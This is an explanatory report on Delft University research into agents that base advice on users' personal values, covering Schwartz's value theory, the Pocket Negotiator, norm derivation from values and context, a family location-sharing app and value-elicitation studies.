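# Personal values in behaviour-support and negotiation agents: the Delft research

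## What the agents are and how the Delft work began

A behaviour support agent is software that helps a person carry out or change everyday behaviour through reminders, advice or conversation. A negotiation support system advises a person who is bargaining, while a negotiation agent makes and answers the offers itself. Computer scientists at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, among them Catholijn Jonker, Birna van Riemsdijk and Myrthe Tielman, have worked on all these kinds of software since about 2008. They share the view that the program should hold an explicit record of its user's personal values, meaning what that person finds important in life, and should base its support on that record.

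People exercise for different reasons, but a simple fitness app pursues one target whatever the user's reasons. In *Linking actions to value categories*, Moonen and Tielman (2020) asked seven Delft researchers to name the three kinds of value most likely to motivate each of 40 everyday actions. For exercise, the researchers favoured achievement, then security, then self-direction (the wish to think and act independently). A user who exercises for the sense of achievement might welcome a personal best to beat, but someone who mainly wants to stay independent in old age might find that target off-putting and get more from a daily walk.

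*An Introduction to the Pocket Negotiator* (Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2017) describes a job negotiation in which the underlying interest is family life. Salary matters because children cost money, but working hours, the chance to work from home and the security of a permanent contract matter too. If an employee renegotiating her contract asks for a higher salary and her employer refuses, software that has stored only "more salary" has no alternative to suggest. If it has also stored her interest in family life, it can suggest asking for two days a week at home instead.

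In both cases the person takes the last step. The Pocket Negotiator, the Delft group's negotiation support system, proposes an offer, which the user can adjust before putting it to the employer herself. A negotiation agent would send the offer itself. The two can use the same calculation. The strategy that produces the Pocket Negotiator's advice by default also controls the opponent in the practice version, where it makes its own offers. A mistake is more serious when an agent sends the offer, because the other side has already seen it, whereas a user can ignore a bad suggestion.

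### Values, goals, preferences and norms on the way to work

An example from *What Can I Do to Help You?*, by Tielman, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, helps distinguish the main terms. Alice and Bob both want to cycle to work more often. Alice can take the bus, walk or cycle, and normally takes the bus. Bob can only drive or cycle, and he drives.

Suppose Alice and Bob both want to cycle more often. That is their *goal*, a concrete change that each wants to bring about. A *personal value* underlies the goal and guides many other choices as well. *What should I do?* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2018) names two values that cycling promotes, health and sustainability. Alice might care about her health and Bob about sustainability. A *preference* is a ranking of concrete options. Alice, for example, might prefer the bike to the bus and the bus to walking. A *norm* is a rule that requires,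 allows or forbids an action in given circumstances, such as "do not cycle to work when it snows".

The distinction matters when it snows, because cycling becomes less healthy but remains just as sustainable. Alice's ranking may therefore reverse while Bob's stays the same, even though neither has changed their values.

The *user model* is the agent's stored picture of all this, together with the user's habits and circumstances. Circumstances can affect which kind of support works. If Bob stops driving and still goes to work, he has to cycle, so an agent could help him cycle by discouraging the car. Discouraging the bus may not get Alice to cycle, because she could walk instead.

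The literature uses these words less consistently than this report does. The Pocket Negotiator asks its users about "interests", which play much the same role as values. Tielman and colleagues remark in their 2018 paper that the norms they derive amount to a person's preferences about their own behaviour. The psychologist whose work the Delft researchers draw on counts values as a kind of goal.

### Schwartz's theory, and why values appealed

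The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defines values in *Basic Human Values* as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values are more abstract than norms and attitudes, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations, and each person ranks them by priority. Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements that every society has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of groups.

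| Value | What it aims at | Place in the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
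| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

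The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. For instance, someone who pursues personal success will often have less time for friends who need help. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. Researchers in 18 countries added values they thought his survey might have missed, and found no eleventh basic value.

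Values appeal to software designers because one value can guide many decisions. Tielman and colleagues list some things a person might reasonably want from a support app: a reminder to take an umbrella only when rain is coming, an earlier warning for a job interview than for a meeting with friends, and a call to the doctor only if the forgotten medicine was crucial. A programmer could write each of these in separately, but the Delft group thought it more sustainable to represent the motives behind people's actions. They chose values because these are general and stable over time. An entry for "health" applies to umbrellas, medicine and cycling, and also to choices nobody thought of when they designed the app, whereas a list of preferences covers only the options somebody has already ranked.

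The negotiation work gave another reason. Jonker and colleagues point out that people typically do not know their preferences in advance and work them out by engaging with the subject. If a system starts by asking users to rank contract terms, they may not yet have a complete ranking to give. The Pocket Negotiator therefore starts with the interests behind the terms.

Because values are general, their meaning depends on the situation. Moonen and Tielman note that safety means one thing when a person chooses a car and another when she chooses a doctor, so a program has to tie each value to particular actions before it can use it. People can also find their values hard to report. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, writes that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when a choice brings two of them into conflict.

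Personal values are fairly stable, though less so in young people. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) gave 270 people aged 20 to 28 the same questionnaire three times, four years apart. They measured how well people kept their places relative to one another on each value, with a coefficient of 1 meaning that nobody moved. The average was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. They also compared each person's own ordering of the ten values over time. For three quarters of the group, the correlation was above 0.45 in the first interval and above 0.61 in the second.

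Later studies also followed older people. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two long-running German surveys and found that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly. A 12-year panel study, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (2022), found change mainly in young adults and none in the oldest generation. Circumstances explain some of this change. Schwartz describes how people whose jobs give them freedom come to care more about self-direction, and how parents of dependent children limit their pursuit of stimulation. An agent's record of its user's values might therefore stay accurate for years, but the agent has good reason to ask about them again when the user starts a new job or has a first child.

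### Three projects

The Pocket Negotiator came first. *The Pocket Negotiator, synergy between man and machine* (Jonker, 2007) is an application for a Dutch Vici research grant to build it. *Creating human machine synergy in negotiation support systems towards the pocket negotiator* (Hindriks and Jonker, 2008) presented the plan at a conference in Delft in December 2008. Jonker's starting point was that people negotiate badly. Her application cites a finding that fewer than 4 per cent of managers reach an outcome good for both sides when tested. Even on issues where the two parties want the same thing, people miss the agreement half the time.

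Jonker's remedy was to divide the work between the computer and the person. The computer, which does not tire or get upset, would search the huge space of possible deals and advise on offers, while the person would supply background knowledge and deal with the opponent. She thought full automation was impossible, partly because the general knowledge involved was too complex for a machine and partly because people do not always know their own interests. Computers have gained a great deal of general knowledge since 2007, but the second reason does not depend on the technology, and it recurs throughout the later work.

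The research used labour agreements and house purchases as test domains. TU Delft's *Pocket Negotiator* page lists four strands of the work. Wietske Visser worked on ways to express preferences without numbers, Joost Broekens on emotion, Alina Huldtgren on how the system should draw out a user's preferences and explain itself, and Tim Baarslag on bidding strategies. Jonker supervised all four with various colleagues. The page also mentions a machine "negotiating on his/her behalf", so the group was considering the step from a system that advises users to one that negotiates for them.

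Van Riemsdijk led the second project, CoreSAEP (*Computational Reasoning for Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners*), which turned from negotiation to daily life. According to the University of Twente's page of that name, she won a personal grant of 800,000 euros in 2014, and the project began in 2017 and was to run until December 2022. It aimed to develop software that supports people without requiring them to adapt their way of living to it. According to TU Delft's *People* page for the project, Jonker worked on modelling values and daily behaviour in terms a layperson could use, and Tielman studied how an agent could turn such knowledge into useful support. Ilir Kola modelled the user's social and physical surroundings. Van Riemsdijk later moved to Twente, and TU Delft's *Current projects* page lists Tielman as principal investigator.

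Hybrid Intelligence is a much larger project, a ten-year national programme led by Frank van Harmelen of VU Amsterdam. It began in 2019 with six Dutch universities and 19 million euros, and Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* (2019) lists Jonker among the participants. The programme aims to amplify human intelligence instead of replacing it. In Leiden-Delft-Erasmus Universities' *Hybrid intelligence and the computer as a sheepdog for humans*, Jonker compares the computer to a sheepdog that extends what a shepherd can do. The same idea is recognisable in her 2007 application. Personal values are only one part of the programme, which has research lines on collaboration, adaptivity, responsibility and explainability. Jonker and van Riemsdijk helped write its research agenda, *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Dignum and colleagues,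 2020).

### The child who left with the other parent

CoreSAEP's ideas go back to a short paper written before the project started. In *Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners*, Van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser (2015) begin with geofencing, which uses GPS tracking to draw a virtual fence around an area that a child or a person with dementia should not leave. They interpret such a system as applying two norms: according to one parent, the child should not leave the area, and if the child does leave, the system should notify that parent immediately.

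Now the other parent comes home early and takes the child along to buy groceries. When the child crosses the fence, the rule sends the first parent an alarm, so the system has worked as designed even though the child is safe. The system can also fail by ignoring norms that its designers left no room for. For example, someone preparing a birthday surprise for the first parent may not want the system to reveal where the child is that afternoon.

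Van Riemsdijk and colleagues argue that adding exceptions, such as one for the other parent and another for birthdays, only postpones the problem. The right norms depend on what the monitored person can do, which dementia changes, and on who belongs to the family's circle, which people join and leave. What counts as unsafe also varies with the neighbourhood, the activity and who the person is with, and no designer can list all these combinations beforehand.

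Their alternative is to store the norms explicitly, as items that the software can reason about and that authorised people can add or change while it is running. They call such a program a socially adaptive electronic partner. It belongs to one owner and takes account of norms from the people around that owner. They regard norms as values made concrete, so the program can also consider the value for which someone created a norm. In the grocery case, the program would recognise that the child has broken the norm by leaving the area, but that the norm exists for safety. Since the child is safe with a trusted adult, the alarm to the first parent could wait.

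This is a clear improvement on the fixed rule, but the program has to detect who is with the child and needs a correct record of whom the first parent trusts. In a custody dispute, the same inference could suppress a necessary alarm. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues allow for such concerns. They suggest that a program might learn norms of convenience by watching people, while people might have to state safety norms themselves. They also want the program to check whether it can comply with a new norm before accepting it, and to tell people when it cannot guarantee compliance, for instance because the network connection is intermittent.

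The paper acknowledges that flexibility brings its own difficulties. Earlier researchers had found that office assistants which learned to behave "better" could disconcert users because their behaviour changed from day to day. Letting people change norms at run time also creates more opportunities for abuse, and the paper gives the example of a school using the fence to catch truants, which it considers unethical. The proposal also lets a program break a norm for the sake of a higher value, which raises the problem of paternalism. The paper is a call for research and reports no working system, so these ideas had not yet been tested with real families.

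In the fence example, a parent sets the norms and the child is subject to them. When Tielman and colleagues took up the subject in 2018, they focused on norms that a program could derive from the user's own values. They reasoned that other people's claims could come later, because a behaviour support agent first needs a good understanding of the behaviour and wishes of the person it is supposed to help.

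## How an agent turns a user's values into advice

An agent that has stored "health" among its user's values still has to work out whether to remind him to take an umbrella. Tielman and colleagues (2018) set out a procedure for this. It starts with the actions open to the user and the values those actions serve, adjusts for the circumstances, and ends with a short list of norms on which the agent can base its advice.

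The Delft research illustrates the role of circumstances with a man called John, who has back trouble. His behaviour support agent helps him live more healthily, partly by encouraging him not to carry things he does not need, such as an umbrella. One day John gets caught in the rain without one and catches a cold. The agent had the right value and a sensible general rule, but it could not represent how rain changes an umbrella's effect on John's health.

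### From an action to a norm

The procedure works on a small two-level tree of actions. The top level is an activity, such as preparing to drive, and the lower level contains the actions that can form part of it. Some of these are necessary, such as finding the car keys, and others are optional, such as taking sunglasses. The trees come from earlier work by Pietro Pasotti with Jonker and van Riemsdijk, who wanted to capture how people think about their own actions.

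Each of the smaller actions gets a number for every value it affects, positive if the action promotes the value and negative if it demotes it. For John, taking an umbrella has the number −1 for health. If the tree gives no number for a value, the agent assumes that the action doesn't affect that value. The agent has to obtain these numbers, for instance by asking the user about his habits.

Tielman and colleagues represent circumstances with contextual factors, each made up of a situation, an action, a value and a weight. For John's umbrella, the factor is ⟨rain, taking umbrella, health, +3⟩. When it rains, the agent adds this +3 to the usual −1, and the result of +2 means that taking the umbrella promotes his health. The situation can be anything that the description of the action leaves open, including the time of day, the place or the people present. Each factor applies to only one value,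 so snow can make cycling less healthy without changing its number for sustainability.

The agent then turns the numbers into norms. A norm is a list of five items, ⟨*deoc*, *e*, *ac*, *a*, *C*⟩. Here *deoc* is the type of norm (obligation, prohibition or permission), *e* is the person it applies to, *ac* is the activity at the top of the tree, and *a* is the smaller action. *C* is the set of circumstances in which the norm holds, and it can be empty. For example, one of John's norms for leaving the house is ⟨obligation, John, leaving the house, taking umbrella, {rain}⟩.

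A necessary action always produces an obligation, whatever the user's values. For any other action, the agent adds up the numbers for all the values involved and looks at the sign of the sum:

- above zero, the action becomes an obligation;
- at exactly zero, it becomes a permission;
- below zero, it becomes a prohibition.

"Obligation" here means only that the user's own values favour the action on balance. The procedure does not address how hard an agent may press the user to act on that obligation, which is a question about paternalism.

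John ends up with two norms. In general he should not take the umbrella, but when it rains he should. Both apply when it rains, so the agent resolves the conflict with *lex specialis*, a legal principle by which the more specific norm takes precedence. This means nobody has to write a separate norm for dry weather, and the agent never has to establish that it isn't raining.

### Sunglasses, bright sun and a late start

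In the paper's longer example, a driver is getting ready to leave. Finding the car keys is necessary and taking sunglasses is optional. The relevant values are safety and punctuality, and the relevant circumstances are bright sun and running late. Tielman and colleagues list the resulting norms but give no numbers, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose taking sunglasses scores +1 for safety and −1 for punctuality, because finding them takes a moment. Bright sun adds 3 to the safety score, and running late subtracts 2 from the punctuality score.

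| Circumstances | Safety | Punctuality | Sum | Resulting norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | −1 | 0 | You may take sunglasses |
| Bright sun | +4 | −1 | +3 | Take sunglasses |
| Running late | +1 | −3 | −2 | Do not take sunglasses |
| Bright sun and running late | +4 | −3 | +1 | Take sunglasses |

Together with the obligation to find the car keys, these are the five norms in the paper.

The agent derives norms first for no special circumstances, then for one circumstance at a time, and then for combinations. It adds a norm only if the sum has a different sign from that of a simpler norm that would otherwise apply. A passenger in the car, for example, affects neither safety nor punctuality in this tree, so the agent adds no norm about passengers.

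Sun and lateness together need their own norm because the norms for each alone conflict. On a bright morning when the driver is late, she should take her sunglasses under one norm and leave them under the other. Neither norm is more specific, so *lex specialis* does not resolve the conflict, and the agent has to go back to the numbers. With the numbers above, the sum is +1 and the driver should take the sunglasses. If running late subtracted 4 instead of 2, the sum would be −1 and she should leave them. If it subtracted exactly 3, she could do either. The norms for sun alone and lateness alone would be the same in all three cases, so an agent that had kept only those norms could not work out what to do.

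The formula printed in the paper does not quite match this calculation. For a circumstance *f* and an action *a*, it is *s* = Σ{*v* + *n* | *v* ∈ *v*(*a*)}, where each *v* is one of the action's value numbers and *n* is the number for the circumstance. Read literally, the formula adds *n* once for every value, although a contextual factor concerns only one. Bright sun would then give (1 + 3) + (−1 + 3) = +6 instead of +3. Running late would give −4 instead of −2, and the two together would give +2 instead of +1.

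The signs stay the same here only because the sum without any circumstances is zero. If the sunglasses were in the attic and scored −5 for punctuality, the sum would be −4 in ordinary weather. Bright sun should raise it to −1, so the driver should leave the sunglasses where they are. The printed formula raises it to +2, which favours fetching them. The formula exaggerates the effect of circumstances more when an action affects more values.

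This is probably a slip in the notation. A year later, in *Deriving Norms from Actions, Values, and Context*, Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2019) described the calculation in words as the sum of the value numbers for the action and the context, which counts each circumstance once. That description is the better one to use when programming the method.

### Choosing between two routes

The 2019 paper also extends the method to choices between alternatives. Taking sunglasses is an optional part of preparing to drive, but a person going to the doctor has to choose either route A or route B. In the paper's example, route A normally promotes safety by 2 because it has less traffic. Late at night route B is quiet too, and a contextual factor of −5 lowers route A's effect on safety to −3.

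For such exclusive alternatives, the option with the highest score becomes an obligation and the others become prohibitions, whatever the sign of the sum. Options that tie for the highest score become permissions. Suppose that route B is quicker and scores +1 at any hour (again an illustrative number). The agent would recommend route A by day, when it scores 2, and route B late at night, when route A scores −3. The rule always yields an answer, but the answer can sound more definite than it should. If both routes were bad for the user, the less bad one would still be an obligation, and a lead of a tenth of a point would be enough to prohibit the other.

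Tielman and colleagues also state four requirements for the resulting set of norms:

- The agent should be able to derive the norms without further input from the user.
- The norms should support the user's values as far as possible.
- They should contain no conflict that the agent cannot easily resolve.
- None of them should be redundant: a user who already has to take route A does not need a norm telling him to take it in the rain.

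To meet the requirements, the method needs permissions as well as "do" and "don't", because a specific norm sometimes has to cancel a general one without imposing the opposite.

Deriving norms this way makes them easy to update, because the agent can work out the whole set again when a number changes. A user could also change a norm by hand, and the agent could then check whether the new norm conflicts with the others. Tielman and colleagues would not rely on manual changes alone, because they expect such changes to be difficult for users and to leave gaps.

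### What the sum takes for granted

Adding safety to punctuality assumes that a point of one is worth as much as a point of the other, which philosophers call commensurability. Saving enough time can then make up for any loss of safety, a trade some people would refuse. The numbers are also hard for users to supply. Most drivers could say that sunglasses help in bright sun, but few could say whether they help three times as much as a late start hurts. The umbrella case is easier because both numbers concern health.

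Tielman and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is not trivial. They adopt it so that an agent can compute an answer, and they leave open whether later research could relax it. In their view, the essential requirement is that the agent can compare actions by how well they serve the user's values. That is reasonable, but the 2018 paper offers no other way to make the comparison, and every norm about the sunglasses depends on the common scale.

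More surprisingly, the method records how much an action affects a value but not how important that value is to the user, so two drivers with the same tree receive the same advice even if one cares far more about being on time. The researchers had turned to values partly because people differ in what they find important. They name a measure of importance as one of the first things to add, and suggest multiplying each number by the importance of its value.

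With the illustrative numbers, if a driver cares twice as much about punctuality as about safety, the sum for sun and lateness together becomes 4 − 6 = −2, so the agent would now advise her to drive into bright sun without sunglasses. The method gives no way to decide whether that is good personalisation or a reason not to put safety on the same scale as a few minutes' lateness.

Tielman and colleagues mention another option, which Stephen Cranefield and co-workers proposed in 2017. Each value has a threshold, and once the user reaches it, the value temporarily counts for less. The agent would then mention cycling less often to a person who has already had plenty of exercise this week.

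Later work includes the importance of each value in the calculation. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024) simulates many interacting software agents, each with a separate set of importance weights for each context. The weights in each set add up to 1. How much a value matters to an agent can therefore change with the context. In the Delft method, context changes only how an action affects a value, so the method cannot represent someone who cares more about punctuality on a working day than on holiday.

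The norms also don't show how important each piece of advice is. Ignoring the advice about sunglasses might delay the driver by a minute, but without the car keys the driver can't leave at all. The tree marks the keys as necessary, yet the agent expresses both pieces of advice simply as norms. Tielman and colleagues suggest attaching penalties to norms or ranking them by how much is at stake for the user's values. Ranking would need little new information, since the agent has already computed a sum of +3 for bright sun and +1 for sun with lateness, and then kept only the sign. An agent that kept the sums could use a quiet message for small matters and an alarm for large ones.

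The trees also leave out other people. A tree can contain the action of sending a text message but not the person who receives it, so the agent cannot derive a norm that the user owes something to someone else. It was sensible to start with the individual user, but many reasons for being on time involve someone who is waiting.

The 2019 paper also assumes that circumstances act independently, so that the agent can add their weights. Real circumstances often interact. For example, rain makes an umbrella useful, but a strong wind makes it useless even in the rain. A designer could enter "rain with strong wind" as a separate situation, but that would bring back the long lists of combinations that van Riemsdijk and colleagues had objected to in the case of the virtual fence. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the wider field, describes keeping up with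 circumstances as one of the hardest parts of aligning AI systems with human values, because the context can change from one decision to the next.

### When a rule comes from society

In the Delft method, an agent has little reason to break its own norms, because each norm already expresses what the user's values favour, and a different norm applies if a relevant circumstance changes. Tielman and colleagues contrast this with the work of Trevor Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil, who also connect norms, actions and values but take the norms from society. Because those norms exist before the agent starts to reason, it has to consider when breaking them is justified.

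The British rule that drivers keep to the left serves safety and helps everyone make progress. If a parked van blocks the lane, a driver who obeys the rule has to stop behind it. If nothing is coming the other way, she can pull out to the right, which breaks the rule but keeps her moving without reducing safety. She could also get past by driving on the pavement, but that would endanger pedestrians. By considering the values behind the rule, she can work out both that she may break it and how. If a car is approaching, her choice depends on whether she ranks safety above progress, and most people would wait.

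This kind of reasoning requires less arithmetic. An agent needs only a ranking of the values and information about whether an action promotes or demotes each one, not a score such as +3 for pulling out. The 2018 method leaves out this ranking, which other people must be able to accept because they share the road.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the Delft method. The agent assumes that a situation makes no difference if nobody has defined a contextual factor for it. An agent with no factor for black ice would give the same advice about cycling on an icy day as on a dry one. An agent that reasons about the purpose of a rule is more likely to handle situations its designers did not foresee, provided it can predict the effects of its actions in them.

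### Finding the change that would help

An agent can tell from the norms what its user's values favour. The user may agree but still find it hard to act that way. The 2023 framework of Tielman and colleagues starts with a person at that point, such as Bob, who has already decided to cycle to work more often. The framework itself doesn't include values, and the researchers mention them only as one way software might work out beforehand what a person wants to change.

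The framework again uses a tree of actions, but with more detail. Going to work is an exclusive choice, since Bob either drives or cycles. Other actions allow one or more options. Cycling has two required parts, getting the bike keys and riding the route, and an optional one, putting on a raincoat. The tree also marks some actions as ambiguous because they can occur for other reasons. Bob might pick up his bike keys while tidying the house, so helping him find them might not get him to cycle.

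The agent combines four things: what Bob could do, what he does now, what he wants to change or keep, and where he wants help. Simply adding cycling to Bob's present behaviour would have him driving and cycling to work at the same time, which the tree rules out, so the agent looks for the smallest set of further changes that makes the result possible. Bob has to stop driving, get his bike keys and ride the route.

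From this the agent identifies two indirect ways to help:

- A *cause* is another change that would necessarily bring about the one Bob wants, such as giving up the car while still going to work.
- A *possible obstacle* is something that has to happen if Bob is to succeed. If he can never find his bike keys, that may be what stops him.

Giving up the bus is not a cause of cycling for Alice, because she could walk instead. It would be a cause under the same definitions if she told the agent she did not want to start walking.

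Tielman and colleagues programmed the definitions to check that they gave the expected answers and then surveyed 120 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing service. Each participant saw six of 22 short scenarios and chose which other changes a system could usefully help with. Their answers varied widely, with an average of about five different combinations per scenario. One answer was clearly more popular than the next in only half of the scenarios.

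The participants then rated complete sets of support, with 0 as the neutral point. The results favoured the framework in two of the three types of scenario. For example, where a person could do several things at once, the set with both causes and possible obstacles averaged 7.45, and an empty set averaged 0.46.

For exclusive choices, possible obstacles still scored 6, but the set of causes scored −0.48, below the 1.66 for offering no extra help. The reason was the advice that someone who wants to stop driving to work could stop going to work. This is logically correct, because the change is certain to achieve the goal, but no human adviser would suggest it.

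To correct this, Tielman and colleagues used the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people tend to say as much as they need to and no more. By this reasoning, someone who wanted to give up going to work would have said so. The revised framework therefore assumes that a person who wants to stop doing an activity in one way still wants to do the activity. The researchers made this change after the survey and did not test it on new participants.

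Another result suggests a drawback of leaving values out of the framework. In one scenario, a person visits a cousin every weekend by taxi and wants to stop in order to save money. The bus and the bike occupy the same position in the tree, so the framework treats them alike. Participants preferred the bike, probably because it is cheaper. An agent that also had a number for how each option affects the user's spending, as in the 2018 method, could have made the same distinction. The two methods complement each other here, since the framework finds the available changes and the 2018 method could rank them.

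The survey measured whether the suggestions made sense to people imagining a situation, but it did not test whether an agent using them would get anyone to cycle.

### Families, locations and conflicting agreements

Before these frameworks, Alex Kayal had worked at Delft on a case in which other people set the norms. His doctoral thesis, *Normative Social Applications* (Kayal, 2017), supervised by Mark Neerincx, van Riemsdijk and Willem-Paul Brinkman, is about apps that let parents and young children share their locations. Parents mostly use such apps for safety, but constant monitoring can take away a child's privacy and the chance to learn responsibility.

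Kayal began with focus groups of six parents and six children in a Dutch town, and gave the families maps, cameras and notepaper to record their daily lives for three weeks. He concluded that values connected the main elements of family life in his material: what people do, what worries them and what holds them back. Norms could support those values, so he built an app around agreements, which computer scientists call social commitments. A father might ask his daughter to share her location with him when she is at the park, or not to share it during certain hours. She can accept or decline, and the app follows the agreements she accepts.

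Kayal tested whether the agreements helped by having children aged 7 to 11 try two versions of the app at their after-school care. One version only let them check in at a place and share their check-in with others, and the other added agreements. The children carried out "missions" that imitated everyday situations, and 31 of them tried both versions, a week apart. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about their values, with scores from 0 to 10.

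| Measure | Without agreements | With agreements | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 6.8 | 7.4 | Yes |
| Independence | 6.2 | 6.6 | Yes |
| Parents worry less about the trip to school | 6.0 | 6.5 | No |
| Parents know where the child is | 8.0 | 7.5 | No |
| Ease and usefulness of the app | 7.3 | 8.2 | Yes |

The gains are modest, and they are in friendship and independence, not in safety, which is the reason parents buy such apps. Kayal suggests that parents might have answered the safety questions differently, but none took part in this test. He also designed the missions so that the agreements would be used, and each session lasted about an hour. The scores therefore reflect what children expected of the app after a game, and a family that used it for months might judge it differently.

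Agreements can contradict each other. In one of Kayal's scenarios, Paul wants to know when his eight-year-old daughter Mary reaches the park, because she is going there alone for the first time. He also does not want her to send him her location between three and five, when he has a meeting. If Mary arrives at four, the app cannot follow both agreements. It originally followed the newer one, a rule that lawyers call *lex posterior*. In *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018) asked whether the user's values would predict the choice better.

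Their model uses five values: friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility. The user divides a pie chart among them to show how much each matters in general, and does the same for each agreement to show which values it supports. The shares in each chart add up to 1. For every value, the model then checks which agreement's share is closer to the user's general share. The paper works through this example:

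| Value | User in general | Agreement 1 | Agreement 2 | Closer to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Agreement 1 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Agreement 1 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Agreement 1 |
| Independence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Agreement 2 |
| Responsibility | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither |

Three values favour agreement 1 and one favours agreement 2. (The paper prints the difference for safety as 0.2. Its own figures give 0.1, but the direction is the same.)

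In the safety row, agreement 2 gives by far the larger share to the user's most important value, yet the model counts safety in favour of agreement 1, because 0.2 is closer than 0.5 to the user's 0.3. The model scores agreements by how closely they match the user's profile, which differs from how well they serve what the user cares about most. Multiplying each agreement's shares by the user's and adding the results, as Tielman and colleagues later suggested, would reverse the outcome for the same user, with agreement 2 winning by 0.23 to 0.21. An agent's advice can therefore depend on how it combines the numbers as well as on whether they are right.

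Kayal and colleagues tested their model online with 396 adults, each of whom played either a parent or an eight-year-old child. The participants solved eight everyday problems by creating agreements, and when two agreements conflicted, they said which they would rather keep. They preferred the newer agreement in 65.5 per cent of the 1,067 conflicts, which gives some support to the app's original rule. They also tended to prefer an agreement to share over one not to share.

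| Information used to predict the choice | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Which agreement was newer | 68.4% |
| Newer agreement, plus the values | 75.1% |
| Newer agreement, plus whether it required or forbade sharing | 77.6% |
| All three | 77.9% |

Adding values to a model that used only recency raised its accuracy by almost seven points, so values clearly carry some information. But the app already has the date of an agreement and the difference between "share" and "do not share" without asking the user anything. Once the model included both, adding the value pie charts raised accuracy by only 0.3 of a point. The improvement in fit was statistically significant but small.

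The study also found that participants largely agreed about which values a given agreement supported, and that the model worked as well with their average opinion as with each person's own. An app might therefore ask users only for their general priorities and use other people's answers to determine which values each agreement supports.

The experiment provides limited evidence about real families because adults played the children. The newer agreement also always appeared on the right of the screen, which may have inflated the effect of recency. Kayal and colleagues warn that users may not easily accept an app that settles their conflicts for them, even if its predictions are accurate.

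In every conflict the researchers studied, the same person had asked for both agreements. For Mary at the park, the model uses Paul's values to decide whether to send out Mary's location. If Mary had made one agreement with her father and a conflicting one with a friend, the app would also need to account for her values, her view of what the others want, and perhaps her father's authority over her. They left that case for later work.

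## How an agent learns which values matter to a user

The Delft procedure derives advice from numbers that somebody has to supply, and a measure of how much each value matters to the user would also need a source. Asking people what their values are would be simplest, but it works badly because people seldom think about their values and, as Moonen and Tielman point out, some do not fully understand the concept.

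Even a clear answer may mislead an agent, because a value means different things in different settings. Suppose a nursing home wants to install a system that detects falls. A resident who generally puts privacy first might still accept the system, because she cares more about safety when she is alone in her room. Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues (2011), in *Elicitation of situated values*, argue from cases like this that designers should find out people's *situated values*, their values as they apply in a particular real-life setting. When someone ranks values without a setting in mind, the ranking may reflect whatever occurred to them at the time, and a designer may understand the names of the values differently than they do.

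This research was part of the Pocket Negotiator project, so it was set in the workplace. An employee might say she wants to be allowed to work at home. If an interviewer asks why, she may answer that she likes to decide where she works, and a further question may reveal that governing her own life is important to her. The value is autonomy, although she never used the word. The conversation also shows what autonomy means to her at work, which an agent could not learn from a ranking.

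### A week of photographs

Pommeranz and colleagues compared three ways of finding out what people value, with six participants aged 24 to 53. Over a week, each person photographed at least ten things they found important, at work and at home, and tagged the pictures in their own words. The day before their interview, they filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is based on Schwartz's theory. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes surprises and wants an exciting life, and rate how similar each person is to them. In the interview, participants explained their photographs to a researcher, who noted the values that came up.

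The three methods mostly agreed, but they differed somewhere for every participant. A senior manager talked about results, recognition and pride, which all relate to achievement, but he did not rate achievement as important in the questionnaire. Power came fourth in the questionnaire for a man who had just started a business, but nothing in his tags or interview reflected it. Four of the six participants rated universalism as important, but only one of them hinted at it afterwards, when he spoke of being tolerant towards his children.

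It is hard to say which method was right. Pommeranz and colleagues suggest that the businessman's questionnaire may show what he believes is important, while his photographs may show what seems important in his daily life. Photographs are probably biased too, since a colleague or a dinner is easier to photograph than concern for people far away. The researchers also had to translate the participants' words into Schwartz's terms to compare the results. For instance, they counted "work-life balance" as self-direction, but another team might have classified it differently.

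The photographs were best at showing what a value meant to a particular person. The senior manager had taken one in a traffic jam, because being alone in the car with some music was a welcome chance to relax. If an agent had only "relaxation" recorded as one of his values, it might have routed him around the jam and taken away that chance.

Participants seldom mentioned trade-offs, though, and an agent needs to know about those when it has to weigh safety against punctuality. One of the few examples came from a man who had given up a 20-minute commute for a job he would enjoy more. Most participants could talk easily about important moments in their lives, but few reflected on how their values influenced what they did.

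Four of the six also found the questionnaire difficult. Pommeranz and colleagues therefore designed a phone application and a website that would offer several ways to reflect, with photographs for some people and stories for others. Counsellors, who help clients with this kind of reflection, recommended starting from something concrete, asking why it is important, and avoiding checklists. If a user contradicts herself, the software should politely ask her to say more instead of pointing out the contradiction. The team had built only prototypes by then, so the paper gives no evidence that the tool worked.

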